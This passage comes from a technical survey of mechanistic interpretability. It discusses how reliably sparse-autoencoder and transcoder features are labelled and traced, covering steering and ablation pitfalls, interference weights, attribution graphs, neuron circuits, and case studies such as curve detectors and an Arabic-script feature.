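Many features also have a clear label for only their input or only their output. Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*, gave each feature one score for how well it captured a pattern in the input and another for how predictably it changed the output. Few features scored highly on both. This is one reason steering often disappoints researchers who choose features by the inputs that activate them. A feature that mainly detects an input pattern may still be important to the network, but its effect on the output may depend on how later parts of the network use it.

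The agent built by Liu and colleagues in 2026 therefore forms separate hypotheses about a feature's input, its output and the link between them. In their running example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The input hypothesis is that words for cats activate the feature, the output hypothesis is that it promotes affectionate words, and the linking hypothesis is that it makes the model more affectionate when the topic is cats.

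To test the output hypothesis, the agent amplifies the feature on text that activates it and lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall. The output score is the share of the total increase that falls on tokens matching the description, minus a penalty for matching tokens whose scores fell. Suppose "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same 5 points but also matches "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. On 100 features, the agent averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for one of the methods that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had proposed.

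Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features from Gemma-2-2B for which both descriptions had passed. The two had the same meaning for only 29.3% of the features, such as one that was active on construction materials and promoted "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the meanings differed but seemed related. One feature, for example, was active on mentions of tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The researchers could not establish a connection for the remaining 7%, including a feature that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

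So even an accurate input label usually doesn't describe what a feature promotes. It is less certain how much the linking hypotheses add, because a language model tests them by judging whether the evidence supports a coherent relation between the input and output descriptions. A second language model agreed with 80.4% of the pass decisions, and the scores tracked the ratings of two human experts fairly closely. But people and language models are both good at seeing connections. One of the related pairs links "alone" to "horrible" and "disgusting", and a reader could probably have justified several other pairings for "alone". A useful control would pair the input description of one feature with the output description of another and measure how often the judges still find a link. Even a convincing link doesn't explain how the network gets from the input to the output.

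### Effects that change with the context

Giving a feature an output label assumes that it has much the same effect on the output wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues tested this on SAEs for one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, ablated it in each one, and recorded the change in every token's score. They then checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

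Suppose ablating a feature lowers the score for "France" by 2 in one context and by 1 in another, and leaves the score for "Japan" unchanged in both. The changes to the two scores are (−2, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in the same direction. Now suppose another feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Ablating it lowers the score for "apple" by 2 when the model should copy "apple", and the score for "car" by 2 when it should copy "car". The changes to these two scores are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which are at right angles. No fixed list of promoted tokens can describe what this feature does, even though it does the same job in both contexts.

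Hoang and colleagues call the first kind of feature value-like and the second pointer-like. The second name comes from programming, where a pointer holds the location of a value instead of the value itself. They took their value-like candidates from a task about which country a city is in. They took their pointer-like candidates from tasks whose answers depended on the prompt, such as copying from a sequence of random words or applying an invented rule.

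Of the 10,632 value-like candidates with enough data, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied but stayed largely within a few dimensions. Of the 239 pointer-like selections (a feature selected for two tasks counts twice), only three had effects in a consistent direction, and another three had effects largely within a few dimensions. The effects were scattered for 74, and the method could not classify the effects of the other 159.

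These numbers depend on the researchers' cut-offs and come from one layer of one small model. We would also expect scattered effects from a feature with no consistent role. To show that a feature helps with copying, researchers could check whether ablating it always lowers the score of the word the model should copy, whichever word that is. If it does, the output label would have to describe a function, such as "promotes the word that followed this phrase last time".

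### How interventions can mislead

An intervention puts the network into a state it might never reach by itself. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment used ten times the feature's normal maximum, which can exaggerate the feature's effects or create new ones. If the cat feature's normal maximum is 4, steering it at 40 adds 20 to the score for "cute" and multiplies that word's odds by about 485 million. A token with a dot product of only 0.05 would normally gain at most 0.2, which raises its odds by about 22%. Steering at 40 adds 2 to its score and multiplies its odds by 7.4, so an association barely noticeable in normal use becomes a strong one.

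Steering can also activate later neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. If a later neuron computes ReLU(0.3f − 5), it stays at zero throughout the feature's normal range, because even at the normal maximum of f = 4, 0.3f is only 1.2. At f = 40, the neuron's activation is 7, and its effects on the output are counted as the feature's. The bridge result is still informative, because a randomly chosen direction would be unlikely to make a model talk specifically about the Golden Gate Bridge. But it doesn't show how much the feature contributes at ordinary strengths, which researchers can measure only by varying the activation within its normal range.

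Ablation can have the opposite problem and hide a feature's contribution. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer could partly compensate. If a feature normally adds 2 to a token's score, and other parts of the model add 1.5 more than usual once it is gone, ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, and a researcher could easily conclude that the feature hardly matters.

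Some of this compensation may happen without a backup mechanism. Language models normalise the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size, so removing one contribution makes the others larger after the division. For example, the list (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). If we replace the 3 with 0, the length falls to 4 and the second entry rises from 0.8 to 1, even though no other part of the network responded to the removal.

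Redundancy can completely hide a feature's contribution. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, ablating one alone has no effect, and only ablating both reveals that the network depended on them. A result for a set of features, such as Hoang and colleagues' set of nine, therefore can't simply be divided among its members.

A large, selective effect can also mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip that engineers understood completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time while the chip ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the other two.

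These transistors each carry out a small step in basic operations such as addition, and none is dedicated to a particular game, although the usual logic of ablation would label them "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Whether a transistor appeared specific to one game depended on which operations the three games happened to use. With more games in the test, the same transistor might have been necessary for several. Similarly, if ablating a language model feature harms only one of the tasks tested, the feature may do something much more general that the other tested tasks happen not to need.

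An intervention can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. In the sentiment calculation based on Makelov and colleagues' argument, copying a value along a mixture of the first two of three internal numbers changed the output this way.

We can expose this by removing the part of the direction that the rest of the network ignores. The later layers don't use the first number, so we keep only the middle one. It is zero on both reviews, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing. The original effect therefore depended on including the first number in the direction. This check requires knowing which parts of an activation the later layers use, which we can't learn from the output alone.

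### When does an effect show that the network uses a feature?

Philosophers have proposed further conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes three criteria that Harding proposed for language models in 2023. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

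In the sentiment example, the first number carries information that the network doesn't use, and the middle number carries no information. Only the last number meets both the first and second criteria.

A representation differs from a mere correlate in that it can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a small network in which one internal variable tracks whether two faces have the same expression. If this variable has the value for "same" when the expressions differ, that error helps explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

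We could test the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a similar way. Suppose a model reads a description of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, another red suspension bridge, and wrongly identifies it as the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature was active and ablating it leads the model to name the right bridge, we could reasonably say the feature had misrepresented the bridge in Lisbon. Making the model claim to be a bridge is weaker evidence of misrepresentation, because the researchers caused that error.

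Other philosophers disagree about how use relates to success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines cases where relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. In some language models, for example, activity along one direction orders historical events by date. Williams points out that such correspondences are easy to find and may be coincidences. The activity may also match the dates only because the dates match some other pattern, perhaps in how people write about different periods, and that pattern may be the real explanation for the model's behaviour. Williams therefore asks for evidence that the network exploits the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task.

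Yetman considers success too strong a requirement. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they still have a map of Toronto. Yetman instead requires the information to enable robust behaviour, which small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. The state must also play a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion, and also objects to tying representation to a single task because a map should help its owner get from any part of the city to any other.

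The disagreement affects which experiments count. For Williams, a good experiment would show that the model's performance gets worse as the correspondence becomes less accurate. For Yetman, it would be more important to show that the feature has the expected effect across many tasks and wordings. The effects in Hoang and colleagues' experiments varied so much that few features are likely to pass that test if they have to promote the same tokens everywhere. More would pass if they only had to perform the same function, such as copying whichever word the prompt calls for.

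Both accounts require more than a successful intervention. The mixed direction in the sentiment example plays no role in how the network normally reaches its answer, so it fails Yetman's requirement that a feature be part of the mechanism. It also fails Williams's requirement, because it can't explain the network's normal success.

Beckmann and Queloz interpret the Golden Gate Bridge result more generously, as showing that the model actively uses the feature to generate its output. Steering at ten times the normal maximum shows that the model can respond to the feature, but to show that the model relies on it, researchers would have to ablate the feature and ask ordinary questions, such as what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. If the model then failed on questions about this bridge but still answered similar ones about other landmarks, the evidence that it uses the feature would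 be much stronger.

Even this result could come from different mechanisms. The feature might raise the score for "Golden" directly, or it might activate a feature for San Francisco landmarks that raises the score. If the total effect on the score is the same, measurements of the output can't distinguish the two.

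## What do the connections between features add?

Researchers can use the connections between features to distinguish these two mechanisms. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature raises the score for "Golden" directly, its direction has a large dot product with the output vector for "Golden". If it works through a feature for San Francisco landmarks, its direction has a large dot product with the direction that activates that feature. Researchers can calculate both dot products from the weights of the model and the SAE, without running the model on any text.

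### How one feature affects another

An active SAE or transcoder feature adds its decoder direction, d, to the residual stream, and its encoder row, w, determines what activates it. Researchers describe this as writing along d and reading along w. If feature i writes to the stream before feature j reads from it, the connection between them has the weight

Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · wⱼ

Multiplying this weight by i's activation gives i's contribution to j's input.

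Suppose a feature T reads along (1, 0) and has a constant of −0.5. Feature A writes along (0.6, 0.8), so its weight to T is 0.6. Feature B writes along approximately (−0.3, 0.95), so its weight to T is −0.3. On one text, A has an activation of 2 and B has an activation of 3. The input to T is

2 × 0.6 + 3 × (−0.3) − 0.5 = −0.2

ReLU turns this into zero, so T is inactive. Without B, the total would be 0.7 and T would be active.

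We could never learn that B suppresses T from T's activating examples, because they don't include texts on which B keeps T inactive. Ablating T on such a text would not help either, since T is already at zero. For example, A might respond to the word "bridge", B to card games, and T to bridges that people can cross. A test with near-misses might show that T is inactive in texts about the card game, but only the connections would show that B is the reason.

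The weight Vᵢⱼ is the same for every input, and only the activations change. A complete list of T's weights would therefore help to predict its behaviour on untried inputs. The list would still leave out the information that attention heads carry from one feature to another, in amounts that depend on the text, and the indirect effects that a feature can have on another through features in between.

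### Describing features from their weights

Liu and Deng also used weights to find out what SAE features read, by comparing each feature's reading direction with the model's input token vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the earliest layers read a coherent group of tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Almost no features in those earliest layers promote a coherent group of output tokens, so judging them by their outputs alone would miss this function.

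They also calculated how features affect attention. An attention head forms a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. If feature i contributes qᵢ to the query and feature j contributes kⱼ to the key, the score for the pair is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √n

where n is the length of the head's queries and keys. Liu and Deng converted these scores into shares of attention and looked for specialists. A query specialist would direct more than 95% of some head's attention to just ten features. A key hub would receive, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. They found both at every depth in all three models.

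Ablation confirmed that these features affect attention. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature active at the same position, depending on the experiment. For key hubs, the median ratios were 9 to 37. In the two Gemma models, features without a coherent group of tokens also tended to have stronger attention scores than features with one, though their scores overlapped substantially. This suggests that some features are hard to label because they mainly help move information between tokens.

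The calculation covers only the next layer, and it handles each feature's contribution to a query or key separately, although a real query combines many contributions. Liu and Deng ran the ablations on the text that activated each feature most strongly. Their results show that a feature can redirect attention, but they do not show what the model gains from this.

### Interference weights

Superposition makes it difficult to infer a feature's role from its largest weights, because overlapping directions create connections even between unrelated features. If a feature for Hebrew poetry writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a feature for tax law reads along (1, 0), the weight between them is 0.6, the same as A's weight to T. This weight adds noise if the two features are sometimes active together and has no effect if they never are.

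Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) call these interference weights and suggest that they may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits over all inputs. In one experiment, they trained two small networks from different random starting values to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights the task required were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

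Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified specific interference weights in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which produced about 331 million weights.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other contributions lower the score for "utions" enough that the model rarely gives it much probability. Whenever the weight does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse, yet it would come first in a list of the largest weights from "IN".

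Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness to separate useful weights from interference. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the prediction loss on average. The loss was about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

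The remaining 15% would still be about 50 million weights for a single-layer model. This method also removes some slightly helpful weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, although many of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimated that the most helpful 2.4% of weights would account for 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that choosing better features would reduce this number, but that filtering the weights better would not help much.

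Their experiments also include a real counterpart to B. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, and its strongest examples come from lists of declarations in computer code. The weight from the line-break token itself is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. Most of the feature's positive input comes through attention to surrounding code, such as the word "public", and is about as strong at a space as at a line break. The negative weights keep the feature inactive at the spaces, so it is selective for line breaks largely because of tokens on which it is inactive or only weakly active.

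A cheaper way to filter interference can remove exactly this kind of connection. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, weighted each connection by how often and how strongly its two features were active together:

filtered weight = Vᵢⱼ × (average of fᵢfⱼ) / (average of fⱼ)

This filtering removed many unrelated connections from a feature that promotes the names of games. But if B always keeps T inactive, the product of their activations is always zero, and so is the filtered weight. The formula therefore gives the same result for a connection that never matters and one that always prevents activation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it handles inhibition poorly.

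### How an attribution graph is built

Another way to avoid most interference weights is to consider only one prompt, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and their connections contribute nothing. Ameisen and colleagues do this with attribution graphs, which map the features that contributed to one output.

They first trained a transcoder to replace the model's MLPs. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

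They then run a prompt through the original model and record how much each token attends to the others. The graph treats these attention patterns as fixed, along with the factors that normalise the residual stream. This makes the path from one feature to the next linear, so each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

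The weight now includes the routes through attention, which are fixed for this prompt. If T were active and A had an activation of 2, the edge from A to T would be 1.2.

The transcoder does not reproduce the MLPs perfectly. For each layer and token, the researchers add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output as an error node. Error nodes have edges to later features but no incoming edges, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this corrected "local" replacement model from a full replacement model, which uses the transcoder's outputs without correction.

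Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. For each node, they convert the sizes of its incoming edges into shares that add up to 1, then multiply the shares along each path to the output. If A supplies 60% of T's input and T supplies half of the output's input, A has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 along that path. They keep the nodes with the most influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

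### A traced case: 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Arithmetic was unusually convenient because they could record each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These records completely describe each feature's behaviour on that type of prompt.

The graph contains parallel paths. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths, which include features for sums near 92, estimate the size of the answer. The paths combine to give 95.

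To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations of the features for numbers ending in 6. The features on the last-digit path weakened, those that estimate size were mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98. The researchers warn against concluding that the model added 9 to itself for the last digit, even though 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

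The connections explain why the model needs the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" at all. Before ReLU, a feature that reads directly from two numbers a and b has an input of the form u(a) + v(b) + c, where u and v are the contributions of the two numbers. Writing I(a, b) for this input, we get

I(1, 4) + I(2, 3) = I(1, 3) + I(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one input on the right must be positive too. But 1 + 3 is 4 and 2 + 4 is 6. No feature can therefore respond to exactly the sums that equal 5 in one step from the two numbers. The network needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations, and a later feature can collect the combinations with the right result.

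The intermediate feature is easy to mislabel without knowing these connections. When the researchers looked only at ordinary text, they thought it represented sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow when it was active. That label fits its strongest examples and its effect on the output. But features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed the features that promote numbers ending in 5, and each covers only some of the sums ending in 5.

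### How accurate are the graphs?

The substitutes capture only part of the original model. For the 18-layer model, the full replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. These were fairly hard cases, in which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

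The share of a graph that error nodes account for varies widely. In one example, features and input tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, and about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The failures are worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

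To check the edges, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the feature pairs. In a broader test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

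A successful intervention is weaker evidence for a graph than it may seem. When attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the weights used to draw the edge. The real test is whether later features and the output also change as predicted. The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the answer, which suggests the selected features were only part of the mechanism.

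The transcoder can also produce the right output by different steps from the original model. Suppose the original model uses A to compute B in one layer, and B to compute C in a later layer. A cross-layer feature that detects A could write B and C directly. The transcoder's outputs would match the original model's on ordinary text, but the graph would show no connection from B to C. In the original model, removing B would also remove C.

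Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. When they used a cross-layer transcoder, the graph reduced these repeated steps to features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but if the original model has this mutual reinforcement, the graph omits it.

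Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared a transcoder's features with a network's known components. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. They then trained a transcoder on one layer, with the same number of features and the same limit on active ones. These matched settings gave the transcoder the best possible chance of finding the neurons, and its normalised error was only 1%. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and that of the closest transcoder feature was 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, at about 0.47. Transcoders may therefore be the better tool for tracing circuits, but an accurate output is poor evidence that the features match the network's own components.

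### Attention, inactive features and other prompts

The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns, because they are held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War showed that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

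In principle, researchers can break attention down into features too. Since a head's score is a product of a query and a key, it is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ fᵢ fⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the activations of the features at the two tokens, and sᵢⱼ is the pair score Liu and Deng calculated. If 100 features are active at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for those two tokens alone. Several heads may also share a single function. Ameisen and colleagues proposed training substitutes for attention layers, as they had for MLPs, to make these calculations easier to interpret. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later published replications and extensions of attribution graphs.

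A graph also normally leaves out inactive features, so T would not appear in a graph of text where B keeps it inactive. Haiku has features that promote answers such as "I can't answer that", and features for familiar names suppress those features. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore has to include the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works well if someone already suspects which comparison matters, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

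Generalising from one graph to other prompts is also hard. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Different features promoted the same word in different contexts, so a graph for one prompt might not contain the features that matter for another.

### Circuits in neurons and sparse networks

Researchers can avoid the errors that substitutes introduce by tracing the network's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons because they used the MLP's output, where individual coordinates have no special role. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

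They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, for example whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they left its neurons unchanged and set all others to their average activations. Suppose the score for "are" exceeds the score for "is" by 4 in the unmodified model, by 0 when every neuron is set to its average, and by 3.8 when only the circuit's neurons are left unchanged. The faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.95. They also checked whether the preference disappeared when they set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. With an improved way of selecting neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

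Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of more than 80%. Even a short list of neurons can therefore have too many connections for a person to follow.

They also traced how Llama finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

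The groups matched those Anthropic researchers had found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Agreement between two models and two methods makes the steps less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder. But the researchers who chose 23 neurons from 257 already knew the earlier result, which would have made familiar groups easier to find. Their method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't explain them either.

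Another approach is to train networks whose connections are easier to trace. Turner and colleagues describe a study, published by OpenAI in November 2025, in which Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero. Making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but less capable models, and using larger models improved this trade-off. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, who found that the small circuits extracted from such models can misrepresent what the models compute.

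Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. For 14 of 15 further prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction. The median circuit had 12 neurons. Such small circuits are useful for testing researchers' tools, but the model has only five layers and was trained on simple stories. A large model trained without these limits may be much harder to divide into small circuits.

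### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition, which Goodfire has worked on since 2025, starts from a network's weights. Turner and colleagues explain that one early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, aims to divide the network's parameters into simple components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few needed on any input. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses components that each read one direction and write one direction. It estimates how much each component matters by randomly ablating components. Researchers have extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2.

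For example, suppose a weight matrix has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (3, 0). We can split it into two components:

(1.2, 1.6), (3, 0) = (1.2, 1.6), (0, 0) + (0, 0), (3, 0)

The first component takes the dot product of the input with (0.6, 0.8), doubles it and puts the result in the first output. The second takes the dot product with (1, 0), triples it and puts the result in the second output. On the input (0, 1), the second component produces zero, so we can remove it without changing the output. A good decomposition of a whole network would similarly identify the few components needed for each input.

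This changes the unit of analysis from what the network represents to what its weights do. Components can still interfere with each other, because each one writes to a residual stream that others read. Turner and colleagues expect this interference to be similar to the interference between features.

Parameter components may not match connections between features one to one, either. In the earlier example, where two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, the network can double both features by multiplying h by 2. Olah and colleagues use this kind of case to show that one weight can serve two features. A parameter decomposition would find one component where a list of connections between features would contain two.

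## How completely has any single feature been explained?

The most thorough studies of single features come from very small networks, or from the early layers of larger ones, where researchers can follow the connections back to the input. The best-documented features are the curve detectors of an image classifier, a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer language model, and the waves that small networks use to add numbers. We can measure each study against the four claims set out at the start: what activates the feature, what it changes in the output, how the network computes and uses it, and what role it plays over all inputs.

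### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. One of its early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries, each at a different orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Images that researchers generate to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible contain curves.
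2. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly show curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to show imperfect curves.
3. The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves of many orientations and curvatures, and do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. If researchers rotate a photograph that activates one neuron, its activation gradually falls and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active.
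5. The weights from earlier layers form a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that receive input from the curve detectors respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. When researchers set the weights by hand according to this method, the resulting neurons behave much like the trained ones.

Most labels for language model features rest only on examples of text that activate the feature. Fewer are supported by evidence from the model's weights, and fewer still by reconstructing the feature by hand.

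*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) covers one of the ten neurons in particular detail. This neuron is active in 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images, without seeing the neuron's activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The groups matched different ranges of activation well, and clear curves had the highest activations.

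Strong activations are rare, however, so the researchers also weighted each activation by its size and frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The rest came from images in which Cammarata had not seen a matching curve. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and noise, and when they visualised what the previous layer had contributed, they found faint curves in many of the images. Their explanation is plausible, but the visualisation can't fully confirm it, because it would also show a curve if an earlier curve detector had responded to a patch of fur by mistake.

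Simple drawings gave cleaner evidence that the neuron detects curves, activating it by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image. The photographs that activate it most strongly are harder to interpret because many of them show clocks. Angles activated it weakly when one side lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner, so the weak responses look like a by-product of detecting curves, not a second function. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

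The weights explain much of this behaviour. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. If the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

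For example, suppose five positions lie along the curve, each with a weight of 1, and the later neuron has a constant of −3. A smooth curve activates the matching earlier detectors at all five positions, so the later neuron's activation is 5 − 3 = 2. A straight line might match at only two positions, giving 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero.

The earlier detectors have a similar explanation. Simple edge filters feed neurons that respond to short lines, and these neurons feed the line detectors and early curve detectors. The same pattern of weights recurs, rotated, for each orientation, so someone who understands one curve detector mostly understands the other nine.

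### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this account by using it to build curve detectors. The researchers wrote a program that set the weights of a new network from their description of the method, without copying the trained weights. The handmade network had about 50,000 parameters. Its neurons approximated those of InceptionV1 on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, but it handled differences in colour and texture less well.

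Building curve detectors by hand is a demanding test of understanding, because the builder has to choose every weight. A label such as "detects curves" doesn't specify the weights, and a diagram of the important connections leaves out their strengths. The result shows that the method the researchers described is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained neurons use only this method. *Zoom In* reports many smaller weights whose role was not understood. Some of these might help the neurons handle colour and texture, for instance. The weights in the paper's diagrams also combine two steps of the real network and ignore a ReLU between them.

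The claim about inputs has the strongest support of the four, and the account of how the network computes the feature is unusually detailed. The evidence about effects mostly concerns later neurons that use curves, such as circle detectors, rather than the final classification. The claim about the feature's role across all inputs remains open because the researchers could not rule out a rare second function.

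Simple labels are also more trustworthy in some layers than in others. In the layer after the ten neurons, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. The label "tilted circle" explains the two puzzling responses as well as the main one.

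Researchers also had an incomplete list of the network's curve detectors, even after months of work on the ten neurons. Neurons that respond to two orientations partly filled the gaps between the ten neurons' preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the early layers and found more curve detectors that the study of individual neurons had missed. InceptionV1 also contains polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to cats and cars, and some of its features are hard to see in any single neuron.

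### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues looked for a feature that could not be found by examining any single neuron. They chose one from their one-layer language model that is active mainly on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages that use the Arabic script. A computer can easily recognise the script, which was part of the reason for the choice. This let them test the label "Arabic script" on millions of tokens without asking a person or a language model to judge them.

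For each string s, they estimated how much more likely it would be in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole:

score = log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

A positive score means the string is more typical of Arabic-script text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That second share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. The label "Arabic script" is therefore very accurate for strong activations but poor for the weakest. Most of the feature's total activation still came from Arabic-script text, because strong activations contribute more to the total.

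The feature was also inactive on some Arabic text, including several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"). Another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The feature is typically active only on the second token, and another feature is active on the first.

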